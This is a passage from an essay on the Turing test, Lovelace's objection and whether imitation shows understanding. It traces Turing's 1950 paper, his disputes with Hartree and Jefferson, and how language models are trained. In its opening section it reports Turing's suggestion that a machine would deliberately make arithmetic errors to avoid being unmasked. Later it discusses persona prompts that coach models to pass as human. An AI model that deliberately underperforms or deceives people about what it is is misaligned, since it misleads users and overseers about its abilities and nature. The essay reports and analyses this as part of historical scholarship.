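# Lady Lovelace's Objection, the Turing Test, and Whether Imitation Shows Understanding

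## Turing's imitation game and what understanding could mean

The Turing test is a way of judging a machine by conversation. A person exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a human and a machine, and has to work out which is which. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 under the name of the imitation game. In the same paper he answered Ada Lovelace's 1843 claim that Charles Babbage's planned computer could originate nothing. The argument since then has largely been about whether a machine that converses well enough to be taken for a person understands what it says. For decades no such machine existed, but interrogators now often mistake language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for the human player.

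### The game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, begins with a game for three people: a man (A), a woman (B) and an interrogator (C) of either sex. The interrogator sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and must decide at the end which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator. If asked about the length of his hair, for example, he may describe a woman's haircut. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and her best strategy is probably to tell the truth, but insisting that she is the woman doesn't help because the man can say the same. The players' answers are typewritten, ideally sent by teleprinter, so that tone of voice doesn't give them away.

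Turing then puts a machine in the man's place. Typing the answers now also separates intellectual capacities from physical ones, so the machine is not penalized for lacking a face. The interrogator may raise almost any subject but cannot demand a practical demonstration, and the hidden players, whom Turing calls witnesses, may boast freely. His sample questions include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge (the witness declines), a chess problem, and a sum, 34957 plus 70764. The witness pauses for about thirty seconds over the sum and gives 105621, which is wrong by a hundred. Turing does not remark on the error, but later in the paper he explains that a machine playing this game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because its "deadly accuracy" would otherwise unmask it.

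Turing changes the players in the game over the course of the paper. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, counts four pairings (man and woman, machine and woman, machine and machine, machine and man) and takes the shifting details as a sign that Turing was conducting a thought experiment, not designing a laboratory protocol. Some readers have concluded that the machine must pass for a woman. Jack Copeland, in his 2004 introduction to the paper, argues that this is unlikely because Turing later has a man play B. Modern versions usually set a machine against a human of either sex.

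### The criterion and the forecast

Turing judges the machine by comparison, asking whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" when the machine plays as when the game is between a man and a woman. The man-woman game therefore sets the baseline, as both Copeland and the philosopher Diane Proudfoot (2022), in *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'*, point out. Suppose interrogators mistake the man for the woman in 40 games out of 100. A machine then meets the criterion if interrogators pick it as the human in about 40 games out of 100. Experimenters call that share the machine's win rate. Turing never gives a figure for this baseline, which depends on how well the men pretend.

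The 30 per cent threshold that people usually attach to the test comes from a different passage, where Turing makes a forecast. He believed that in about fifty years, around 2000, computers with a storage capacity of about 10^9 binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. Many writers have turned this forecast into a rule that a machine passes if it fools 30 per cent of its judges in five minutes. This is why some people claimed in 2014 that a chatbot named Eugene Goostman had passed, after it fooled 33 per cent of the judges in a competition.

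This is a mistake. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* explains, the percentage and the five minutes belong to a prediction about the state of engineering at a certain date, and Turing could have been badly wrong about that date while proposing a good test. The forecast and the criterion can also give opposite verdicts. If men fool the interrogator in 45 games out of 100, a machine that does so in 30 fulfils the forecast but falls well short of the criterion. If men manage only 10, a machine that manages 15 meets the criterion but not the forecast. Turing also didn't treat the forecast as the final goal. In a 1952 BBC radio discussion, recounted in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, he said that a machine would need at least 100 years to stand any chance with no questions barred.

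Even without that confusion, much about the scoring is unsettled. Turing did not specify how long a game should last or how many games should be played. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes another rule in use, under which a machine passes if it does better than chance at convincing interrogators that it is the human. With two players, that means a win rate above 50 per cent, which is harder than Turing's own criterion unless the men in the original game are very good at fooling the interrogator.

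### Three senses of understanding

Turing replaces the question "Can machines think?", which he calls "too meaningless to deserve discussion", with the imitation game. He says that answering the question by looking at how people commonly use the words would amount to taking a Gallup poll. In a 1952 radio broadcast he said he did not want to define thinking. He does not define understanding either, and uses the word in passing when he compares the game to an oral examination that shows whether a candidate has grasped a subject or learnt it by rote. He therefore doesn't explain what a successful machine would have, and people who disagree about the test often use "understand" to mean different things.

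Suppose a woman hears someone compare a friend to "a winter's day", a phrase from one of Turing's imagined conversations, and we ask her what the comparison implies. She says that it is not a compliment, because winter days are cold, grey and short. She can also say whether Christmas Day would be as bad, or what a "wintry" reply to an invitation might sound like. This is understanding as competence, the ability to use words and ideas correctly in new cases. Her answer is also about something, a kind of day that occurs whether or not anyone is discussing it, and the answer would become false if winters turned hot. This is understanding as aboutness. Finally, the phrase may bring a faint chill to mind, or she may notice the moment when the comparison makes sense to her. Understanding as experience means that there is something it feels like to grasp a meaning.

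In most adults, competence, aboutness and experience occur together, which is why we use the word "understanding" for all three. But a person can have one without another. A small child who believes that winter is the hot season has thoughts about winter but answers questions about it wrongly. Someone worrying about a train may answer every question correctly and feel nothing in particular. A typed conversation most directly tests competence. It is evidence of aboutness or experience only if some further argument shows that a competent machine must have them too, and much of the philosophical dispute is over whether any such argument works.

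*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) connects competence with having a mental model of how the parts of a subject fit together. Such a model supports competence that "travels beyond the cases through which it was acquired", whereas good results on a fixed set of test questions may not carry over to other cases at all. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) borrow from linguistics the distinction between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance, which is how that capacity shows on a given occasion. A child may fail a test because its wording confuses her, and a machine may pass because the questions and answers were in its training data. Another useful distinction is between formal competence, the mastery of linguistic rules and patterns, and functional competence, the ability to do things in the world with language. *What does it mean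 to understand language?* (2025) describes early language models as strong in formal competence and weak in functional competence, but concedes that the boundary is hard to place where meaning is concerned.

### Two readings of the test

On the definition reading, passing the test is what it means to think, so anything that passes must be thinking. On the evidence reading, passing is evidence of thinking, but a machine could pass without thinking, just as a person can have a fever without an infection.

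Which objections matter depends on the reading one adopts. One objection involves a lookup-table machine, which converses by finding each reply in a complete stored list of possible conversations. The computer scientists Claude Shannon and John McCarthy described one in 1956, and the philosopher Ned Block made the idea famous in 1981. If such a machine could pass the test without thinking, the definition reading is false, even if nobody could ever build the table. The evidence reading could still be true, because a pass by a real machine may still be informative.

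Copeland thinks the definition reading misreads Turing, and the text supports him well. Turing called success in the game a "criterion", and he allowed that a machine might do something that ought to count as thinking and yet fail because it was so unlike a man. If a machine can think without passing, passing cannot be the definition of thinking. Copeland draws a parallel with breathing, since anyone who breathes spontaneously is alive, but a person can be alive without doing so. His own reading is still stronger than the evidence reading, because he takes Turing to hold that, in the actual world, whatever plays the game satisfactorily does think. The Stanford Encyclopedia is more cautious. On its account, each success should raise our confidence by some amount, more so when the games are long and the interrogators skilled, and later failures can take that confidence away.

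Proudfoot's interpretation fits neither reading neatly. In 1948 Turing had described intelligence as an "emotional concept", meaning that whether we call something intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind as on the thing itself. On Proudfoot's account, a computer is intelligent if, in the actual world and with no limits on the topic, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator. The interrogator's reaction is then part of what makes the machine intelligent, which would explain why Turing built his test around a person who can be fooled. The account fits understanding less well, at least in the sense of aboutness or experience, because most people suppose that an average interrogator could be wrong about whether a machine has either.

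Probability theory gives the evidence reading an exact form. Let U stand for "the machine understands", in whichever of the three senses is at issue:

P(U | pass) / P(not U | pass) = [P(pass | U) / P(pass | not U)] × [P(U) / P(not U)]

The left side is the odds that a machine understands, given that it passed. The last bracket is the odds before the test. The test contributes only the middle bracket, which compares how often machines that understand would pass with how often machines that do not understand would pass. A pass is strong evidence of understanding if machines that lack it hardly ever pass, and no evidence if they pass just as often as machines that have it. The middle bracket may have very different values depending on whether "understanding" means competence or experience.

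### Form, meaning and language models

The interrogator receives only form, the observable shape of language, such as marks, sounds or, here, strings of characters. Meaning is what the form is about, or what someone uses it to convey. Reference, the link between a word and the thing it names, is one part of meaning. The six letters of "winter" are a form that refers to the cold season. Someone who knew no English could learn from enough print that "winter" often appears near "day", "coat" and "cold", but those are words too, as are the words that usually appear near them.

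Turing touches on this when he says that a machine can commit "errors of conclusion", such as typing a false equation, only when some meaning attaches to its output. He does not say who has to attach that meaning. If only the readers do, the machine supplies just the form. But *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) argues that even if a language model does not understand as a human speaker does, whether its words refer to the world is a separate question, because some reference may carry over from its training text, which came from people who were using words to deal with the world. Specialists have not settled whether such models understand. In a 2022 survey that van Duijn and colleagues cite, about half of the researchers in language processing agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

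The machines they had in mind are neural networks, large arrays of adjustable numbers, which developers train to predict text. Barolo (2026) describes the process in *From Tokens To Agents*. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a passage, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. After "The study found that", it might give 8 per cent to "participants" and 6 per cent to "women". The training program then adjusts the numbers to make the token that actually follows more probable. It does this over trillions of tokens, most of them from the web. Developers then train the model further on sample requests paired with good answers. Next, in the method that *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes, people rank alternative outputs, developers use the rankings to train a separate "reward model" that scores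 text, and more training steers the language model towards outputs with high scores. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that training by reward also improves particular skills, such as mathematical reasoning and the use of software tools. Many current models learn from images and sound as well as text.

Nobody writes the finished model's replies in advance. The model starts from a prompt, which consists of the user's message and any standing instructions. It computes probabilities for the next token, a sampling step picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the model produces a stop signal. Because sampling involves chance, one prompt can yield different replies. The prompt matters a great deal in an imitation game, where experimenters often supply a persona prompt telling the model to play a particular kind of person, so a result applies to the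 model and prompt together. The training matters for the middle bracket above. Predicting the next token of human writing is very close to the skill the game measures, and a network might get good at this prediction by learning what the writers were talking about, or by learning a great deal about how their words go together.

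## Lovelace's view that a machine originates nothing, and Turing's replies

If a machine did well in the imitation game, a sceptic could still give all the credit to the people who built it. Ada Lovelace had supplied the reason a century earlier, when she wrote that a machine does what people know how to order it to do and originates nothing. Turing discussed this objection in two parts of his 1950 paper and again on the radio in 1951. But he was replying to several different claims, and Lovelace's own is more careful than most of them.

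### What Lovelace wrote

According to *An Enchantress of Number?*, Lovelace's entire scholarly output was a single paper, published in 1843. It was a translation of a French article by L. F. Menabrea, a military engineer from Turin, about the Analytical Engine that Charles Babbage was planning. Lovelace added her own notes, lettered A to G, and people still read Menabrea and Lovelace's *Sketch of the Analytical Engine invented by Charles Babbage, Esq* for those notes.

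The Analytical Engine was to be a general-purpose calculating machine. It would hold numbers on columns of discs and take its orders from punched cards, an idea Babbage borrowed from the Jacquard loom. Some cards would set the operation, such as multiplication, and others would pick the columns that supplied the numbers and received the result. Lovelace contrasts it with Babbage's earlier Difference Engine, which could only add and could not extend a table until a person had worked out the first entries. Users of the Analytical Engine would have to know the sequence of operations, but they would not have to work out any of the results beforehand.

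Lovelace writes in Note F that the engine could solve a formula that nobody had ever worked out. Her example is the motion of the Moon. Astronomers had published conflicting values for some 295 coefficients, agreeing exactly on only 101 and disagreeing even about the sign of fourteen, and the engine would remove the errors that came from calculation. By her count, three cards used repeatedly would replace 330 in eliminating nine unknowns from ten equations. She adds that people might make up mathematical laws at random and use the engine to get results "which we might not otherwise have thought of obtaining", though she expects little from this beyond "philosophical amusement".

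In Note A, Lovelace argues that the engine could work on things other than numbers. She defines an operation as any process that alters the relation between two or more things. If someone could express the relations between musical sounds in a form that suited the engine's mechanism, she writes, "the engine might compose elaborate and scientific pieces of music", of any length or complexity.

Turing quotes from Lovelace's Note G, which opens by warning against exaggerated ideas of the Analytical Engine's powers, and against undervaluing a new thing once the exaggeration wears off. The engine, Lovelace writes, has "no pretensions whatever to originate anything", and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". Turing's quotation ends there, but Lovelace goes on to say that the engine can follow analysis, the mathematics of general formulas, but has "no power of anticipating any analytical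 relations or truths". Its job is to help people in "making available what we are already acquainted with".

Lovelace's notes as a whole support a stronger objection than her one sentence about originating does. The engine may produce results that nobody has seen, in music as well as in mathematics, but a person must first have found the rules that lead to them and decided that they were worth following. The engine also cannot anticipate a result. A mathematician often suspects that a relation holds long before she can prove it, and looks for a proof because of that suspicion, whereas the engine only follows its cards. Lovelace never defines "originate", so this is an interpretation, but it reconciles Note A, which suggests that the engine might compose music, with Note G, which denies that it can originate anything. The engine would produce the piece, and whoever had expressed harmony as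 operations would get the credit for originating it. That may be too generous to the person, since someone can write down the rules of harmony without thinking of any particular sonata.

### Hartree and the "electronic brain"

Turing met Lovelace's sentence in the work of Douglas Hartree, a Cambridge professor of mathematical physics who had used ENIAC, an early American electronic computer. In 1946 British newspapers began calling such machines "electronic brains". Hartree disliked the phrase, and in November he wrote to *The Times* that computers could do only what their operators instructed them to. Gonçalves recounts that Turing gave a first answer in a lecture early in 1947. In June 1949 Hartree reinforced his case by quoting Note G in a book, *Calculating Instruments and Machines*. He was apparently the first computer pioneer of the twentieth century to acknowledge Lovelace's work.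 Turing named the objection after Lovelace, but he was continuing an argument with Hartree that had already lasted about four years.

Hartree and Turing disagreed about what computers were for. In *Lady Lovelace's Objection*, Gonçalves writes that Hartree stressed their speed and saw uses in physics, logistics, energy and warfare. Turing was thinking of biology and cognition, and of machines that might outdo people intellectually. Gonçalves lists several questions in their dispute, including whether talk of such machines belonged to a fashion for decrying human reason that "leads straight to Nazism". Gonçalves (2024) reports in *Passed the Turing Test* that when Hartree assured the public that computers would automate labour and not thought, Turing answered that "the masters" were as liable to be replaced as "the servants".

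In writing, Hartree was less dogmatic than this suggests. In a passage Turing quotes, Hartree says Lovelace's words do not rule out electronic equipment that could "think for itself", or that could acquire something like a conditioned reflex as a basis for learning. He called the question of whether this was possible stimulating and exciting, and said only that the machines of the time did not seem to have this property. Turing fully agreed with him.

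The disagreement was clearer on the radio. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) describes a series of talks in which Hartree, the mathematician Max Newman and Turing addressed the same audience within ten days in May. Hartree explained that a program can alter its own instructions as a calculation proceeds, but insisted that the machine still follows "literally and blindly" what the programmer has thought out. He then quoted Lovelace, but in his wording a machine "can only do" what people know how to order it to do.

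Lovelace did not write "only", as Turing had pointed out in a footnote the year before. Her sentence describes what the engine can do, and Hartree's version turns this into a limit. Still, the limit is there in what she says about originating and anticipating. Turing admitted this in his talk *Can Digital Computers Think?*, where he said that the rest of the passage tempts one to put the "only" in.

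### The argument from universality

Turing's 1950 paper first responds to the claim that a machine originates nothing by arguing that Lovelace had no reason to believe that the Analytical Engine could think for itself, but that this was not a reason to believe that it couldn't. Turing then argues that perhaps it could.

The argument concerns what Turing calls discrete-state machines, which jump from one definite state to another. His example is a wheel that clicks round by a third of a turn every second unless a lever holds it, and that lights a lamp in one of its three positions. A small table gives the next position for every combination of present position and lever setting. A digital computer can store the table, keep the present position as a number, look up the next one and print what the lamp would do. Turing calls digital computers universal because, with enough storage and speed,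 they can do the same for any discrete-state machine, however complicated its table. The Analytical Engine was a universal computer in design. If some discrete-state machine can originate things, a large and fast enough version of the engine, with the right program, could have imitated that machine, so in a sense the engine already had the capacity to originate things.

Lovelace could accept all of this and still reject the supposition. But she could not easily hold both that Babbage's engine was incapable in principle of originating anything and that some better digital computer might do so. Hartree's open-mindedness about future equipment therefore commits him to being open-minded about the Analytical Engine too, provided that the future equipment is digital.

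In the 1951 talk, Turing offers a reason to grant the supposition. If brains are a sort of machine, a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain, and brains do originate things. He acknowledges that this assumes the brain's behaviour can be predicted by calculation, which the physicist Arthur Eddington had denied because of quantum mechanics. The computer would also probably need at least a hundred times the storage of the machine at Manchester, where Turing worked, and somebody would have to write the program. Turing compares that task to writing a treatise about family life on Mars while stranded on a desert island, short of paper and with no idea what to write.

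Universality implies that if a discrete-state machine can originate things, then some program would make a computer do the same, but it doesn't help us find that program. Turing thought the wisest ground for criticizing the phrase "electronic brain" was that nobody knew how to write such a program. Lovelace's objection rests on the same ground, since she wrote that the engine could do whatever we know how to order it to do.

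### Novelty and surprise

Another version of the objection is that a machine can "never do anything really new". Turing replies with the saying that there is nothing new under the sun, then asks who can be sure that his own original work did not grow from a seed planted by teaching, or come from following well-known general principles. This is a fair demand for equal treatment, because if having had teachers meant that a person's work wasn't original, nobody's would be. But it doesn't show that machines are original too. The cards of the Analytical Engine would have fixed every operation, or at least the rule for choosing it, whereas a teacher fixes very little of what goes on in a pupil's head. Turing's reply is therefore a much stronger defence of a machine brought up like a pupil than of one that works through a schedule.

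Newman had already suggested a harder test. *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, the minutes of a discussion at Manchester University in October 1949, records his view that the whole question rests on a belief that machines cannot do anything radically new, and that people should investigate it by experiment. Kurt Gödel had proved in 1931 that any sufficiently powerful logical system, if it is consistent, contains statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. Newman thought a machine could produce such statements, because there is a definite rule for producing them. He was more interested in whether a machine could have produced Gödel's original paper. That would come close to what Lovelace meant by anticipating a truth, and Turing's replies about the proverb and the seed do not help a machine to do it.

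Turing prefers to answer a different version of the objection, that a machine can never "take us by surprise", because he can meet it directly. He says machines surprise him often. For example, he hurriedly assumes that the voltage at two points is the same, forgets the assumption, and is astonished by the result of the experiment. He expects his critic to answer that the surprise comes from his own creative mental act and reflects no credit on the machine. He says this leads back to the argument from consciousness, which he treats separately, and adds that being surprised by a person or a book takes just as much of a creative act.

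Turing then attributes the view that machines cannot surprise us to the assumption that a mind, once it has a fact, also has all the consequences of that fact. A counterexample is a puzzle he uses elsewhere in the paper, which asks for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. The wording determines the answer, 81, yet most people have to search for it. Similarly, a program can determine its output without its author knowing what the output will be. Turing had put a small program on the Manchester computer that replied to any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to a number they had not tried.

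Turing is right that people don't already know everything a program will produce just because they wrote it, though many infer that they do. But Lovelace does not make this mistake, since Note F is largely about getting at consequences that nobody has worked out.

Turing also answers a claim about originating with a claim about surprise, a translation that the legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix calls "peculiar" in *Computing machinery, surprises and originality* (2021). She argues that a surprise, in the everyday sense, is any event we failed to anticipate, and that we meet such events constantly because we can store and process so little. Turing's surprise about the voltages is of this kind and shows only that he was careless. She contrasts such surprises with wonder, which may make us question our understanding of ourselves or our surroundings. But wonder isn't a sign of originality either,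 because a rainbow can produce it.

Delacroix distinguishes operational autonomy, the kind a pupil has after mastering long division, from creative autonomy, the ability to interpret a set of expectations and make something of one's own out of them. In her view, only creative autonomy lets anyone originate anything. She concludes that "move 37", which the Go-playing program AlphaGo played in 2016, was not original even though it forced experts to rethink the game, partly because it was merely one of the many moves that the rules allow. This is a poor reason, since the rules also allow every move that a human master makes. Her better argument is that the experts, not the program, did the rethinking.

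In the 1951 talk, Turing requires more than surprise. If a program leads a machine to do "something interesting which we had not anticipated", he would be inclined to say that the machine had originated it. The word "interesting" excludes a machine that prints random digits. But a more careful programmer than Turing would anticipate more, so the same machine running the same program would originate less for her than for him. One could instead ask whether anybody could have foreseen the result without doing roughly the same work as the machine. Turing's voltages would then no longer count as original. Lovelace's lunar coefficients still would, yet few people would call a correctly calculated coefficient an original idea, however much labour it took and however much astronomers wanted it. It seems that a machine does not originate a result just because people could not foresee it.

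### Orders whose consequences nobody knows

The version of the objection that most people remember is that a machine does only what we tell it to do. Turing's best reply is to distinguish giving an order from knowing what will result. In the 1951 talk he grants that a machine can do only what we order, since any departure from its orders would mean it had broken down. But people can give orders without understanding what will follow from them. A gardener who plants a seed need not understand germination, and "the plant comes up whether one understands or not".

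Newman made a similar point from the programmer's side. He warned listeners not to picture a computer reading an instruction and choosing to comply, because it "obeys" only as a train obeys the points, going to Crewe or Macclesfield according to how they are set. Jones remarks that the comparison could mislead, since anyone can tell in advance where a train will go. Newman also said that a program of moderate length can set off calculations too complex for even its author to predict, and that Lovelace's dictum should therefore be taken with "some reserve".

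Turing's 1950 paper suggests that a machine given an idea by a person could be compared to a piano string struck by a hammer, since it responds and then falls quiet. The paper also compares the idea to a neutron entering an atomic pile, an early nuclear reactor. In a small pile, the neutron causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing suggests that most human minds are "sub-critical", meaning that an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply, while a few are "super-critical" and may turn one idea into a whole theory. He asks whether a machine could be super-critical too.

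Turing does not spell out the arithmetic behind this picture. Suppose each idea sets off r further ideas on average. One injected idea then leads to a total of 1 + r + r² + … ideas, which equals 1/(1 − r) if r is less than one. The total is two ideas when r is 0.5 and ten when r is 0.9. Once r reaches one, the expected total has no limit. A modest change in a machine might therefore greatly change how many ideas it produces, and experience with small machines would be a bad guide to large ones.

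Turing presented this as one of his "recitations tending to produce belief", not as proof. It leaves out the hard part of deciding which outputs count as ideas. A trivial program can print an endless list of sentences, each built from the one before, without having a single idea. Gonçalves sees Turing's critical pile in the way that some abilities of language models, such as addition, appear abruptly once the models reach a certain size. The parallel is loose, because Turing was describing ideas that lead to further ideas within one mind, not a skill that appears as a model grows. Gonçalves also concedes that the abruptness typically comes from measures that score an answer as simply right or wrong.

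### The child machine

In his strongest reply, Turing describes how people might build a machine that converses even if they don't know how to order it to do so. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people working for fifty years might finish the 10^9-digit program he had in mind for the imitation game, if they threw nothing away. He proposed instead to write a program for a child's mind, which he hoped would be much simpler, and then educate it.

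Part of the education would consist of rewards and punishments. The machine would become less likely to repeat what it did just before a punishment and more likely to repeat what it did just before a reward. Teaching this way alone would be slow. Turing wrote that a child who had to discover the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, "would probably feel very sore indeed". The teacher would therefore also need to give the machine orders and information in some language. Turing had taught one such child machine a few things, but he considered his methods too unorthodox to call the experiment a success.

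A learning machine may sound like a contradiction, because a machine's rules are supposed to describe everything it will ever do. Turing answers that the basic rules stay fixed while less fundamental ones, which hold only for a time, change as the machine learns. He compares this to the Constitution of the United States. People know how to write the basic rules, but Turing expected that the teacher of such a machine would "often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" as a result of its education. Given this, he says, the view that a machine can only do what we know how to order it to do "appears strange".

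Turing's learning machine does answer Hartree. On the radio, Hartree had allowed for programs that modify themselves, but he held that the programmer must think out every modification in detail, and nobody does this for a learning machine. Language models are a good example, since their developers choose the training procedure and text but do not write the replies. Lovelace's position is harder to refute. She could say that the teacher still decides what to teach and reward, and that the machine's accomplishments are a roundabout way of carrying out the teacher's wishes. Turing's description lends itself to this reading, because he calls learning a search for behaviour that will "satisfy the teacher".

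In a lecture at Manchester in about 1951, which Gonçalves discusses in *Passed the Turing Test*, Turing considered what would count as adequate proof that a machine could simulate a human mind. Good performance on a fixed range of tests would not be enough, since one can always make a machine elaborate enough to pass them. Such a machine could be detected because it would keep making the same kind of mistake, unable to correct itself or to take correction from others. A machine that learnt from experience would be much more impressive. But a teacher could also arrange the experiences so that they automatically produced a structure she had intended from the start, which Turing called "a gross form of cheating", almost as bad as hiding a man inside the machine.

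The warning partly supports Lovelace's view. An educated machine deserves credit only if its education left the outcome partly open, and every education aims at some outcome. Turing does not say how open the outcome must be. A reasonable test is whether the machine copes with cases its teacher neither foresaw nor prepared it for, and whether it can change its mind for good reasons when it goes wrong.

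Gonçalves applies the warning with varying severity. In his paper on the test as a thought experiment, he infers that a valid player must have had no special preparation for the game, and hence that nobody has ever seen a practical Turing test. In *Passed the Turing Test*, he holds that language models do realize Turing's idea, because they learn from experience without preprogramming or tricks. Whether a model has been specially prepared depends largely on which stage of its history one considers. When a network learns to predict a vast body of text, nobody has a particular conversation in mind. Later training towards replies that people rate highly aims more at a particular result, and a persona prompt that tells a model how to seem human is very close to the coaching that Turing wanted to avoid.

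### Whose thoughts the machine expresses

Whether a machine can originate anything matters for judging whether it understands, because a conversation is evidence about whoever is responsible for its content. If a machine's makers had foreseen an interrogator's questions and stored good answers, those answers would show that the makers understood the subject, just as a letter is evidence about its writer, not the paper. The machine would only be relaying its makers' thoughts and would have none of its own.

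But understanding does not require originality. A student who can explain Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime number, and can adapt it to a related problem, understands the proof but has originated very little. Dice produce sequences that nobody planned, yet they understand nothing. Understanding as competence requires correct answers that nobody prepared in advance. Lovelace grants that her engine could give such answers within mathematics, since it would calculate values that no one had worked out. For competence, therefore, Turing needs a machine whose makers did not compose its replies, and a learning machine meets that condition even if it never has an idea on the level of Gödel's. AI's recent results in mathematics are more direct evidence than any conversation on the separate question of whether machines can also do what Gödel did.

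Understanding is harder to establish if it requires a machine's words to be about something for the machine itself. A machine's replies might surprise its teachers and still be about something only for the people who read them. Lovelace touches on this in Note B. In her diagrams of the engine, each column of discs has a square beneath it where a person can write the symbol or formula that the number above stands for. The cards alone determine what the engine does, and these inscriptions, which she calls "arbitrary memorandums placed there at pleasure to assist the spectator", have no effect on it. Even if the engine filled a column with a number that nobody had foreseen, a person would still have to write underneath whether it was a distance to the Moon or a note in a tune.

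## Turing's view that sustained conversation is evidence of understanding

Lovelace's objection concerns where a machine's results come from, whereas the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, a contemporary of Turing's, objected that a machine produces them without thought or feeling. In *The mind of mechanical man*, a lecture he gave in London in June 1949, Jefferson (1949) refused to accept that "machine equals brain" until a machine could write a sonnet or compose a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", rather than by a chance arrangement of symbols, and know that it had written the piece. He allowed that engineers could easily make a mechanism signal pleasure or grief, but denied that it could feel them.

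*The Times* reported the lecture the next day and asked Turing for a reply. According to Gonçalves, Turing doubted that even writing sonnets was beyond machines, though he thought the comparison a little unfair because another machine would be a better judge of a machine's sonnet. He gave his serious answer in the 1950 paper, and the positive case for the test starts from that answer.

### The polite convention

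Turing argues that if felt emotion is what counts, as Jefferson demands, then the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine and feel oneself thinking. By the same standard, the only way to know that a man thinks is to be that man. This is solipsism, the view that one can be sure only of one's own mind. Turing says it may be the most logical view to hold, but it makes communication difficult, since A will believe that A thinks and B does not, while B believes the reverse. People avoid arguing over this by adopting "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He expects most of Jefferson's supporters to give up their objection rather than accept solipsism.

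In *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1991) argues similarly that we all use some form of Turing test on one another in everyday life. When we ask a stranger for directions, we assume they can understand us without inspecting their nervous system.

The weak point in Turing's argument is the assumption that behaviour is our only reason for believing that other people have minds. I know that my own talk about pain goes with pain, and other people have bodies, brains and childhoods much like mine. It is reasonable to expect similar causes to have similar effects. A machine that talks as people do shares hardly any of these causes, so one can doubt that it feels anything without doubting that other people do. Turing does not discuss this middle position.

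Likeness of body and brain matters little for understanding as competence. Suppose we met Martians, came to enjoy their conversation, journals and films, and then learned that their minds worked on quite different principles from ours. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that they were not intelligent, though the paper is otherwise hostile to the Turing Test. Likeness matters more for understanding as experience, where we have only our own case to generalize from. Turing admitted that there was some mystery about consciousness, but he did not think anyone had to solve it before answering his question.

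### The oral examination

Turing also points out that examiners already use the game, without the human competitor, in the viva voce, or oral examination, to find out whether a candidate understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". He probably took the parrot comparison from Jefferson, whose lecture cited Descartes's observation that a parrot repeats only what people have taught it and never uses words to express thoughts of its own. Gonçalves reports that Turing marked this passage in his copy of the lecture.

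Turing then imagines examining a machine that has written a sonnet beginning with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well or better, and the witness replies that it wouldn't scan. The question tests whether the witness can apply the metre to a phrase that is not in the poem. A witness who had memorized that sonnets use ten-syllable lines would still have to notice that "spring" is a syllable shorter than "summer's".

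The interrogator next proposes "a winter's day", which scans perfectly well, so the witness can no longer object to the metre and has only the meaning to go on. The witness answers that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. This shows a grasp that the line is a compliment, which the wrong comparison can ruin even if it fits the metre.

Then the interrogator asks whether Mr Pickwick, the genial hero of Dickens's first novel, reminds the witness of Christmas. "In a way," says the witness. The question tests a loose association that no dictionary would give, and it also leads the witness into an apparent contradiction. The interrogator observes that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick would surely not mind the comparison. The witness replies that the interrogator can't be serious, because "a winter's day" means a typical one and not a special one like Christmas. To answer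 this way, the witness has to remember what it said earlier, see why the two remarks seem to conflict, find the distinction that reconciles them, and recognize that it is being teased.

The form of the examination matters more than its subject because each question depends on the previous answer. A candidate cannot prepare the whole exchange without foreseeing every turn it might take. Turing asks whether Jefferson would still call such "satisfactory and sustained" answers "an easy contrivance". Turing takes Jefferson's phrase to cover tricks such as playing a recording of someone reading a sonnet.

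However, the witness in Turing's viva never mentions a feeling. Jefferson asked for a poem written out of emotion, but Turing's example is a poet who can defend its choice of words. The viva is a good test of understanding as competence, but someone who has never been in love could pass a viva on Shakespeare's sonnet.

### Moor on inductive evidence

In 1976, the philosopher James Moor developed the idea of the oral examination into an explicit theory of evidence. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, quotes Moor's objection to Turing's plan to replace the question "Can machines think?" with the game. Moor asks how anyone could judge whether the game is a suitable replacement if the original question is too meaningless to discuss. He argues that we care whether a computer can play the game only because success seems connected with thinking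 in the ordinary sense. Moor therefore kept the original question and treated the game as "a source of good inductive evidence" for answering it.

Shieber separates two inferences here. The first is that a machine that has replied sensibly to some questions can probably reply sensibly to others. The second is that if a machine can converse sensibly on any subject, the best explanation is that it thinks. Neither inference is certain, and Moor accepted that later evidence could overturn the conclusion, as with any other hypothesis.

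Douglas Stalker objected in 1978 that a computational procedure would explain the machine's conversation better than thought would. Moor answered that the hypothesis of thought was at least as good. Stalker's explanation is true of any computer, so it does not compete with Moor's. A computer would be following procedures whether or not it understood, just as the brains of good and bad students both obey the laws of chemistry. The useful question is which kinds of procedure could produce the conversation.

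### How much a pass is worth

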